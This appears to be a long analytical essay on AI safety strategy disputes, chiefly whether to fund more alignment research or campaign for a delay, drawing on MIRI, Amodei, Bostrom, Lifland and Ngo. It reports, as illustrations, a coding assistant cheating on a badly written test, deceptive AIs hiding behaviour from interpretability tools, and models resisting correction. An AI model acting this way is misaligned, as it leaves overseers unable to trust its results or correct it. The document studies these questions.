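The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made delaying frontier AI development its top priority in 2024. It had turned to the alignment problem around 2003 and concentrated on technical research from 2013, first on the theory of agents and later on projects that involved more engineering. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* gives two reasons for the change, both of them forecasts. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. It still supports some technical work, but in its 2024 communications strategy it says it wants to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, because it believes nothing less will stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

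By 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies also wanted slower progress, so people argued more about how much to slow down and what to give up for it. A delay also does harm, because people will die during it of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. Whether to accept those deaths in exchange for a lower risk to everyone is a value judgment.

### One more researcher or one more campaigner

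Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers together lower the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points a year, and that a two-year delay would let them lower it by another 4. One more researcher would then lower it by about 0.002 points in a year. A campaigner who spends the same year pushing for the delay would match this by making the delay 0.05 percentage points more likely, because 0.0005 × 4 = 0.002. If the deaths during the delay count as much as 1.5 points of risk, the delay is worth only 2.5 points, and the campaigner would have to make it 0.08 points more likely to match the researcher.

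Nobody can tell whether a year of campaigning changes a probability by 1 in 2,000, so this choice depends mostly on a strategic estimate. It also depends on the person's skills. A commenter on MIRI's announcement wondered whether staff who may have been hired for their technical knowledge could switch to policy and outreach, which need different skills.

Pessimism about alignment research doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for campaigning for more time. If a year of research removes very little risk, two more years won't help much either. MIRI's position makes sense because it wants a halt long enough for people to find a realistic way forward, which may be different from current research.

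### The calls of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324 a few days later and named Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among them.

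Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues for preparing this way because without that groundwork, companies and governments will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to do it by much worse means. Because the letter asked only for the option, people who disagree about when to use it could still sign.

Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now considers current models a gold mine for alignment research, and thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He wants companies to take longer over safety without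 halting training or technical progress. In November he repeated that an actual pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, both reacted badly to the September essay. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

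Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and he wants to stop the car. He first described Amodei as proposing to slow down to 50, but changed this to 85 after the November essay.

### Getting the time and using it

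Companies may race even if they would all prefer that everyone slowed down, because each does better by racing whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' situation to this prisoner's dilemma. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee, so that rivals can check one another's promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Mowshowitz reports that they are doing good things but not giving evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

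The time gained may also be much shorter than the rules suggest. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own 14 days are much shorter. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects. These are the median results from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*:

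| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer period are very uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks but continued its other research. Lifland estimates the effect of this delay at only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low.

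On these figures, the 60–90 day period would provide less than half of one extra year. Amodei also wants an agency to have the power to extend this period and to stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. Those measures could provide much more time, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) notes that he doesn't say where the levels should be.

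Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, because he thinks people are too far from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up safety research. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

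Amodei also thinks China must not overtake the United States. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), he would combine slower progress with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and considers the danger of being overtaken manageable.

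All of these disagreements are over strategic estimates. Two people could resolve every one and still disagree about whether to delay.

### Two years against one percentage point

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion people now alive, so roughly 1.5% of them would die during a two-year delay.

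Suppose a two-year delay in building advanced AI lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 1 percentage point, and that advanced AI would otherwise have prevented all deaths in those two years. The delay would then lead to about 125 million deaths, or 1.5% of the world's population, and save an expected 83 million people, or 1%. Someone who counts only people now alive should therefore reject the delay.

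Someone who also cares about future generations has more to lose from extinction. Let w be the weight they give to all future people together, as a multiple of the weight they give to everyone alive. If the delay lasts T years and removes Δ percentage points of risk, and AI would have prevented a share s of the deaths, they should accept it when

Δ·(1 + w) > 0.75·T·s

For someone who counts only the living, w is zero. With a two-year delay that removes 1 point, the verdict depends on s as follows:

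| Share of deaths AI would have prevented | Cost of the delay in points | Verdict if only the living count | Weight on future people that reverses a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | Reject | More than 0.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | Reject | More than 0.2 |
| Two thirds | 1.0 | Indifferent | – |
| Half | 0.75 | Accept | – |

A person accepts the delay in every row if they care at least a little more than half as much about everyone who might ever live as about everyone alive today.

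When only people alive today count, the conclusion also changes if AI is dangerous enough. If launching now has a 40% chance of killing everyone, AI can save at most about 60% of the people who would die during the delay, which reduces the loss from waiting to 0.9 points. The years that cures take to reach patients matter much less, because a two-year delay pushes the whole schedule back by two years and so still adds about two years of deaths.

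Counting lives gives the death of an 85-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. This is reasonable if AI would make everyone young again, since both would lose centuries of life. But suppose AI would only cure today's diseases, and the people it saved would live another ten years on average, while the average person has 40 years left. The delay would then take away 0.15 years of life per person (1.5% × 10) and save 0.4 years (1% × 40), so even someone who counts only the living should accept it.

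A delay can also harm future generations if it leaves humanity exposed for longer to other threats that safe AI would have removed. If those threats carry an extinction risk of half a percentage point a year, a two-year delay adds about one point of risk, which cancels out the benefit if the delay lowers the risk from AI by one point.

Leaving those other threats aside, whose interests count matters only if a two-year delay removes less than 1.5 points of risk. If Amodei's "greatly reduce" means 5 points, people with either set of values should accept the delay. The same is true at 2 points a year, the figure used earlier to illustrate how speeding up AI adds risk. Many people who treat a slowdown as a dispute over values may instead disagree about what researchers would achieve in the extra time.

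### Superintelligence as surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case for counting the deaths during a delay. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

He looks only at the interests of existing people, which he calls the person-affecting perspective. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to build it, launching with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

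(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on rejuvenation. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

In practice people can also wait. In Bostrom's timing model, the initial risk p₀ falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, so a yearly fall of 10% turns a risk of 20% into 18%. If g is that proportion, r = −ln(1 − g), and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, the best time to launch is

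t = (1/r) · ln[p₀ · (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the expression is about 1.07 and t is about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
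| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8.2 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, most people would die before waiting helped them.

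Other values change the answer even when the facts stay the same. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. Under the basic model, the best choice is to launch at once. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, they should wait 29 years. If they also expect life after launch to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. If they are moderately averse to gambling with the years they already have, they should wait 4.4 years.

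Bostrom also considers a version in which the pace of safety research varies. He expects rapid progress just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them, and slower progress as they solve the easier problems. In many scenarios the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei also thinks time is worth more when researchers have better models to study, but he believes the valuable period has already begun.

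One of Bostrom's simplifications makes short delays look more harmful than they are. He assumes a constant death rate and, to get an average of 40 remaining years of life, sets it at 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual 0.75%. People mostly die when they are old, so few of those now alive will die in the next few years. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting removes 2 points of risk. At Bostrom's death rate, deaths during that year offset about 2 points, which is why waiting soon stops being worthwhile in his model. At the actual rate, they offset about 0.6. In the fifth year, waiting still removes 1.3 points, more than deaths would offset even if the death rate had risen to 1% by then. The simplification matters less over several decades, as today's population ages, but it weakens his case for keeping delays to a few months.

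### The replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström replies that Bostrom has come out mostly in favour of rushing, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Besides appealing to the interests of future people, he gives a reason against haste that applies even if only existing people count: he is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. So at least part of his disagreement with Bostrom must be about how large the risk is, or how far a delay would lower it.

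A LessWrong commenter on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the paper in support of speeding up AI, even though it disclaims any particular policy. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't claim that the person-affecting perspective is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and so worth examining separately. His paper leaves the perspective that includes future generations for later work. Bostrom had recognised the conflict between the two perspectives long before. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, records that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people alive now might otherwise die before the technology could save them.

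Life expectancy is an average, so it also hides differences between people. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Many people would refuse to kill 8 billion so that the rest could live very long lives, even if this raised the average. Someone who cares mostly about future generations might consider the 97% chance of extinction worse, because if 97% of people died, about 250 million would survive and could rebuild.

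Even among existing people, interests conflict. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.14% chance of dying in the next two years, so they gain much more than they lose from a two-year delay that removes 1 percentage point of risk. A sick person with a 10% chance of dying each year has about a 19% chance of dying during the delay and should want to launch. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off will usually want to launch sooner than someone who weighs everybody equally.

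Bostrom's objections to an actual pause are mostly strategic. He worries that governments might exempt military projects, drive the work into secret programmes, build an oppressive system to enforce the ban, or never lift it. He worries less about a leading company that uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks any lead is currently only a few months, which is much shorter than the delay Lifland wants.

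### The number that nobody gives

Bostrom says whose interests he counts and shows how his answer changes with different values. The other participants are less explicit, though this hardly matters for MIRI. If the initial risk is 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best policy in Bostrom's basic model is to wait 35 years, and if there is no safety progress, the best policy is never to launch. Someone who counted only existing people but shared MIRI's forecast would therefore also want a very long halt, so Bostrom and MIRI could disagree about policy almost entirely because they disagree about the risk.

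Amodei is open about the benefits he values, writing that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. He also says that people can make the risks of AI "very small", but he doesn't put a number on this or say how much risk he would accept to have cures a year sooner. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, but he doesn't put a number on that confidence either. High confidence could mean a 1% chance of catastrophe or a 0.01% chance, and reaching the lower figure might take many more years. Trump, in his remark about winning, expresses a preference for national advantage but doesn't say what risk he would take to get it.

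Mowshowitz, following the writer Scott Alexander, has asked Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. If Amodei says yes, his main objection to a pause is that nobody can arrange one, and evidence about verification or China's intentions could change his mind. If he says no, as Mowshowitz expects, he thinks the benefits of AI and the prospects for building it safely outweigh the risk even without a race. He would still need to say how many percentage points of risk a year's delay would have to remove before he accepted it. For someone who counts only people now alive and expects AI to prevent every death, the threshold is about 0.75 points.

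## What the six disputes have in common and where they differ

Here are the six disputes side by side.

| Dispute | Main testable claim | Decisive strategic estimate | Value judgment | What has moved someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Supervised fine-tuning could have made an equally usable chatbot | How much sooner dangerous AI comes because of RLHF | Little divides the main participants | Habryka's arithmetic led Christiano to accept that ChatGPT raised investment by 2–5% |
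| Interpretability | Probes built on SAEs generalise better than ordinary ones | Whether dangerous AI leaves time for slow research to pay off | Whether understanding is worth having for its own sake | The failure of that prediction helped turn Google DeepMind's team towards pragmatic work |
| Legible problems | Safety methods make hidden faults harder to find | How long leaders would wait for a fix | Little | Dai's argument made one reader care slightly less about AI-assisted weapons |
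| Theory or experiments | A method chosen on one model works unchanged on the next | Whether it still works on a model that can resist correction | How much evidence to demand before relying on a method | Better audit results calmed Leike; the behaviour of larger models led Hubinger to lower one of his risk estimates |
| Automated alignment research | Agents can reduce known failures when they have a score to raise | What share of alignment research people can check | Little | The agents' engineering was better than nine of 11 forecasters expected |
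| More research or more time | Researchers can learn useful safety methods from current models | How far a delay lowers the risk, and whether governments would enforce one | Whose deaths count, and how much risk to accept | More capable models led Amodei to want an extra year or two; gloomier forecasts led MIRI to want a halt |

In every row, two people could agree on the testable claim and still reach opposite conclusions because their strategic estimates differ. The disputes over RLHF, legible problems and delay depend mostly on what companies and governments will do. Those over interpretability, theory and automation depend more on what future AI systems will be like. Every new model provides a little evidence about future systems, and results have changed minds most clearly in this second group. Google DeepMind's turn away from SAEs shows that an experiment can change an agenda, at least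 for a team that already thinks AGI may be near.

When people have changed their minds about what companies did or will do, it has more often been because of arithmetic, as with Christiano and Habryka, or documents. A recent example involves Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and later at OpenAI. Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI. He had criticized Amodei for being unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power. Ngo withdrew this claim after commenters on the essay produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months.

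Another commenter told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of mainstream alignment work, had liked OpenAI's RLHF paper. Yudkowsky had actually praised a follow-up paper, mainly for measuring how the method breaks down when pushed too hard. Ngo said the comment moved him a little from thinking the work had gone wrong predictably towards thinking it was a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight, but Yudkowsky's praise was weaker evidence for this than it seemed.

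### Values and untested facts

Judging by these six cases, the participants disagree much more about untested facts than about values. In one dispute, values can change whether someone supports a delay that removes little risk, and in another they affect how much evidence someone wants before trusting a safety method. In the other four, hardly anyone defends a different goal from their opponents.

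No survey seems to have measured this. A study would have to ask people which facts would change their choice of agenda, and then whether they would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, reports data on the demographics, personalities and views of about 125 alignment researchers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 people and says it isn't a systematic survey. When it reports that some number of respondents held a view, the rest may not have discussed it. A few interviewees objected to the project itself because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of impact.

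The closest attempts in 2026 were two rounds of polls by CaML, a research group that was deciding where to focus its own work. In June, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) invited forum readers to vote on contested statements, such as that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, a model's first, general training. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* followed at the end of July. Some of its statements bear on the disputes here, such as that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compares readers' views with those of 14 researchers, who privately rated their agreement on an 11-point scale. CaML describes the exercise as an initial probe meant mainly to start discussion, and says it would welcome research that tracks disagreement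 more accurately.

A vote on such a statement doesn't show why two people differ, but some of the comments do. One statement was that work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) matters more at the margin than work on existential risk. A respondent to CaML gave two answers, based on the same facts but different values. As a utilitarian, they weren't sure that a future in which humanity survives would be good on balance, but as a humanist, they would rather concentrate on everyone surviving.

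Another respondent doubted that much alignment work reduces s-risks in particular, but said that such work should have priority if it existed. This person's crux is factual, although the question seems to be about values. If no agenda reduces extreme suffering better than the others, caring more about suffering is not a reason to switch agendas.

A commenter under Ngo's essay suggested a value judgment that could matter even in the dispute over RLHF. Some people care most about whether humanity survives, and others about how good the future will be if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that the future would then be half as good as it could be, for an expected value of 40 out of 100. A project that lowers the chance of survival to 79% but raises the quality of the future from 50% to 52% of its potential would increase the expected value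 to about 41. Someone who cares only about survival should oppose the project, while someone who also cares about quality might support it. The commenter thinks this difference partly explains why some people worry less than others about capability spillover. Those who worry less would still need a reason to think the project improves the future that much, and that is another strategic estimate.

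The apparent agreement on values may also reflect who takes part. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety* complained that the organisers of one poll had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos by central members of that cluster, then presented the results as what leading thinkers believe. The commenter guessed that those invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on the subject. The six disputes have a similar bias, since most participants already consider an AI catastrophe a leading problem. Including patients waiting for a cure, or people mainly worried about discrimination by present systems, would probably bring more disagreement about values.

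### Waiting for evidence

There is a good case that the disputes are entirely about facts rather than values, and will end when the evidence arrives. Every strategic estimate in the table concerns a matter of fact. Even Bostrom and MIRI may disagree mainly about the size of the risk. Some old forecasts can also be checked already. Ngo, though a severe critic of Christiano, says that events have vindicated Christiano's prediction that AI would advance much more gradually than Yudkowsky originally expected. Ngo also remembers Leike arguing in 2019 that AGI was about six years away, which was closer than most people's guesses at the time but still too early.

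*Disagreements about Alignment* explains why this may not be enough. Physicists accepted quantum mechanics because it correctly predicted results that classical mechanics got wrong, and anyone with the equipment could check. Two alignment agendas may make the same predictions about every existing system and differ only about AGI. The essay describes a spectrum of opinion. At one end, researchers think that aligning weaker systems shows how to align AGI, so ordinary experiments will lead to agreement. At the other end, they think success on weaker systems is no evidence about AGI. Researchers near the first end could therefore believe they had solved the problem while others saw no evidence that they had. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because the two groups disagree about what such experiments show.

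Even when evidence does arrive, it may not end the argument. Some safety researchers justified speeding up AI early by saying it would prevent an overhang and the sudden jump in capabilities that might follow. They often expected a limited supply of chips to keep later progress slow. Many people now think AI systems could improve their own software so quickly that capabilities would take off even without more chips. Ngo concludes that the worldview behind the overhang argument no longer makes sense.

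A commenter disagreed, arguing that an earlier takeoff would have fewer chips to run on and so should be slower. Another replied that chip investment will probably be growing fastest just as the takeoff begins, which would make the timing about as bad as possible. A third used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing but now considers recent events reasonable evidence against it.

The participants have all seen the same events, but they disagree partly because they are estimating different things. Ngo emphasises how soon dangerous systems arrive, while the defender of the overhang argument emphasises how fast progress is once they are close. Both could be right about their own estimates, and they would still have to decide whether a slower takeoff is worth having dangerous systems sooner. Settling this would require knowing what would have happened if safety researchers had held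 back, which nobody will ever observe.

### Different meanings of "alignment"

People may be talking past each other, as some did in CaML's polls. One person said his answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions. Another changed an answer a lot after learning what the organisers had meant. Several readers rejected the statement that animal suffering will not persist after AGI because they took it to mean that suffering would fall to zero. The organisers meant that it would fall overwhelmingly, as when someone says France has solved hunger.

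Technical terms cause the same problem. Researchers often divide alignment into an outer part, choosing the right training objective, and an inner part, getting the model to pursue it, but they draw the line in different places. Suppose a company rewards a coding assistant for passing tests, and every test used in training is sound. After release, the assistant encounters a badly written test and cheats. Some researchers would say the outer part succeeded because the developers never gave bad feedback on the training data. Others would say it failed because people never wanted an objective that rewards passing a bad test. The two groups could therefore recommend different fixes even if they agree about everything the assistant did.

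In the comments on Ngo's essay, the ambiguity of "legible" obscured a larger disagreement. One commenter, following Dai's argument, said that solving visible problems early gains nothing, because companies would eventually notice them and there would be as much time to work on them then. The reply was that "legible" had two meanings. A problem may be clear enough for a company to want to fix it, but not nearly clear enough for the world to stop until somebody does. Separating the two meanings made it clearer that the claim about equal time depends on Dai's assumption that the world would stop.

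In these cases, better definitions resolve some of the disagreement, but people still dispute a forecast. Definitions play almost no part in other disputes. Christiano and Habryka argued about estimates in weeks and dollars, which would be the same if neither had used the word "alignment". Ngo similarly advises Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, to drop the words "safe" and "aligned" and ask which concrete properties of today's systems would carry over to much more capable ones. Marks's team studies how people can supervise AI on work that is hard to check. Ngo's question is the main one in the dispute between theory and experiment, and using plainer words doesn't make it easier to answer.

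Sometimes, though, the definition contains the value judgment. Anthropic's early papers aimed for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Ngo objects that much of what Anthropic counted as harm, such as offensive remarks, reflected its politics. People who disagree about what is offensive will also disagree about how to define "harmless", so they can't use a definition to settle the dispute.

### Incentives and motivated reasoning

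Ngo's less comfortable explanation is that people can imagine many versions of what would have happened without a project, and nobody can check them, so someone who wants a prestigious job can pick a version in which taking it does good, without lying. Ngo thinks the alignment community made this worse by being too charitable, and too afraid of powerful people, to say when it was happening. He uses "pessimization" for the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals.

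He gives several cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that faster progress in algorithms would help to prevent an overhang of computing power, but later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. Safety advocates who used overhang arguments tended to assume that progress would be limited by whichever input they weren't working on. In 2022, researchers who described their work as alignment had a large part in all three of the leading chatbot projects, at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The excuse that someone else would have built a chatbot anyway is circular if the other teams are also safety researchers making the same excuse.

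Alignment research could also be defined loosely. John Schulman argued for treating WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the web, as an alignment project, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined it, and Ngo calls it the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A commenter who then worked at OpenAI says he told the people involved at the time that this was obviously not a good theory of impact.

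Ngo's most direct evidence is about himself. He says that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once downvoted a post criticizing AI companies, and he thinks he did so because he feared it would alienate OpenAI. This is good evidence that such pressures can affect a thoughtful person's judgment, but weaker evidence about Christiano or Amodei. Ngo admits it is hard to know what led any particular person to endorse an argument.

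Marks responded that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, so he ought to change course if those choices made things worse. But he doesn't think Ngo has shown that they did. Today's AI systems mostly don't cause havoc, and write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. Marks thinks earlier safety work probably contributed to both. Ngo answered that weighing these benefits would require the same kind of counterfactual that he thinks nobody can evaluate reliably. Ngo's own crux is how much people have been rationalizing.

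This partly answers the question Rohin Shah asked in the argument over interpretability, about why Ngo distrusts engineering work. In this essay, Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he can't reason reliably at that scale. So he now seems to reject the estimates themselves, including Shah's.

In an exchange about RLHF, for example, Ngo criticized Christiano's retrospective for leaving out InstructGPT's finding that a small model did better than one more than 100 times larger. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that the small model had probably learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it. Ngo eventually accepted that this could greatly reduce the factor of 100, which changed his view of RLHF but not of Christiano's reasoning. He still thought Christiano should have mentioned the result and explained what was wrong with it.

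Not all incentives push people towards the companies. A commenter told Ngo that his criticism had probably won him more respect than his job at OpenAI ever did, so he might be following incentives too. Ngo grants that readers should be more sceptical of him because his money and reputation come partly from OpenAI. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, described how holding back ideas hurt his group. In early 2023 it discussed several ways to make language models more capable and kept them to itself. It got no credit for the papers it hadn't written, and it struggled to keep staff and find money.

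Kulveit's example suggests that opinions could follow employers even if nobody deceives themselves. Suppose that a project really brings dangerous AI forward by eight weeks. A thousand researchers estimate this honestly, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four weeks. Those who estimate less than eight weeks join the project, and the others stay away. The average estimate will then be

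- inside the project: 8 − 0.8 × 4 = 4.8 weeks
- outside it: 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2 weeks

The outsiders' average is more than twice the insiders', although nobody's estimate changed to suit their job. The difference comes from who joined, but outsiders may suspect insiders of dishonesty, and insiders may suspect outsiders of alarmism. Self-deception would leave different evidence, such as estimates that fall after people take the job. Habryka's recollection that RLHF's defenders changed their argument, if accurate, would be similar evidence.

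Both effects are probably strongest where nobody can check the estimate. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had strong reasons to want SAEs to succeed, but it still published its disappointing results. No comparable test could have disproved someone's belief that a rival was six months behind.

Ngo wants people to treat appeals to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate as rationalization by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by publicly criticizing an employer. A commenter answered that reasoning about what would otherwise happen is hard and inevitably involves some rationalization, but that he saw no good alternative. He thought a rule this strict would demand too much conformity and exclude many good plans. The rule would also apply to critics, because anyone who says that RLHF did more harm than good relies on a counterfactual,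 just as Christiano does.

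## How to separate the testable part from the rest

Critics and defenders of an agenda can write down their reasoning to find out which claims they disagree on, even when they rely on counterfactuals that nobody can check. This takes an afternoon and may save them a year of work on an experiment that would change nobody's mind.

Take an invented project that would train coding agents to admit their own mistakes. Researcher A wants to start it, and researcher B thinks nobody should. They could work through the dispute like this:

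1. Each writes out a theory of change for the project, including who uses the results and when. Each then writes out the other's, and revises it until the other accepts it.
2. They sort the claims into testable claims, strategic estimates and value judgments.
3. For every experiment that anyone proposes, they write down which result would change whose agenda.
4. Each grants all of the other's facts and checks whether their own verdict changes.
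5. They swap their estimates one at a time.

A's theory of change is that the training works, that it keeps working as agents improve, and that companies adopt it, so engineers hear about dangerous mistakes while they can still correct them. B accepts that the training works now but adds that customers trust agents that admit mistakes, so companies sell more agents, investors put in more money, and dangerous systems arrive sooner.

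To tell a strategic estimate from a value judgment, people in a dispute can imagine someone who knows every fact, including the future. That person could settle any strategic estimate but might still be undecided about a value judgment.

| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| Agents trained this way report more of their mistakes | Testable claim |
| The training doesn't make agents better at coding | Testable claim |
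| It will still work on agents that can hide mistakes on purpose | Strategic estimate |
| More trustworthy agents will attract a lot of new investment | Strategic estimate |
| Helping today's users matters even if it doesn't lower the risk of catastrophe | Value judgment |

Many claims have to be split first. "The method is safe enough" combines how often the method fails now, how often it will fail on later models, and how many failures people should tolerate. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did some of this sorting by listing the beliefs its approach depends on. But a team working alone can easily miss a belief that only an opponent would question, so A and B should check each other's lists.

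Suppose A proposes to measure the share of mistakes that the trained agents admit. A would drop the project if the answer were 20% and continue if it were 90%. B would oppose the project either way. The experiment is worth running because it could change A's decision, but it won't end the argument, and both of them should know this before anyone pays for it. If they write down beforehand what they would do given each result, it is also harder for either to claim afterwards that the result never mattered.

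Granting the other side's facts shows whether values are involved. If A accepts everything B believes about investors and still wants to go ahead, perhaps A cares more about today's users than B does. A may also be relying on a fact that neither wrote down, so they should look for one before concluding that their values differ.

### One estimate at a time

The last step needs numbers. In the accounting used earlier, N = b·u − d·h − o, both researchers think that each lost day adds 0.01 percentage points of risk (h) and that the same people's best other project would remove 0.2 points (o). They disagree about how much risk the method removes if people use it (b), how likely timely use is (u), and how many days sooner dangerous systems would come (d):

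- A: b = 2, u = 0.5, d = 10, so N = 1.0 − 0.1 − 0.2 = +0.7
- B: b = 1, u = 0.4, d = 90, so N = 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.2 = −0.7

Now each of them takes over one of the other's estimates and keeps the rest.

| Estimate taken from the other person | A's N | B's N |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| b | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| u | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| b and u | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| d | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Swapping b, u, or both changes neither verdict, but swapping d reverses both. A and B would therefore still disagree after an experiment that settled b at A's figure, at B's, or anywhere in between. B would change sides only if b turned out to be above 2.75, and A only if it were below 0.6, so they should ask how likely such a result is before running the experiment.

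Agreeing about d might not be enough either. A would accept a project that brought dangerous systems forward by up to 80 days, but B would accept only up to 20. If they agree on the midpoint of 50 days, A gets +0.3 and B gets −0.3, so they are still opposed. But these limits do make their task easier, because they only need evidence that d is below 20 or above 80.

Nobody can measure d, but A and B can break it into parts. If they compare models trained with and without the method and agree that better coding accounts for five days, A would attribute the remaining five days to new investment, and B the remaining 85. Their remaining disagreement is then about how investors respond to more trustworthy agents, and they can look for indirect evidence in what happened to funding after earlier improvements in reliability.

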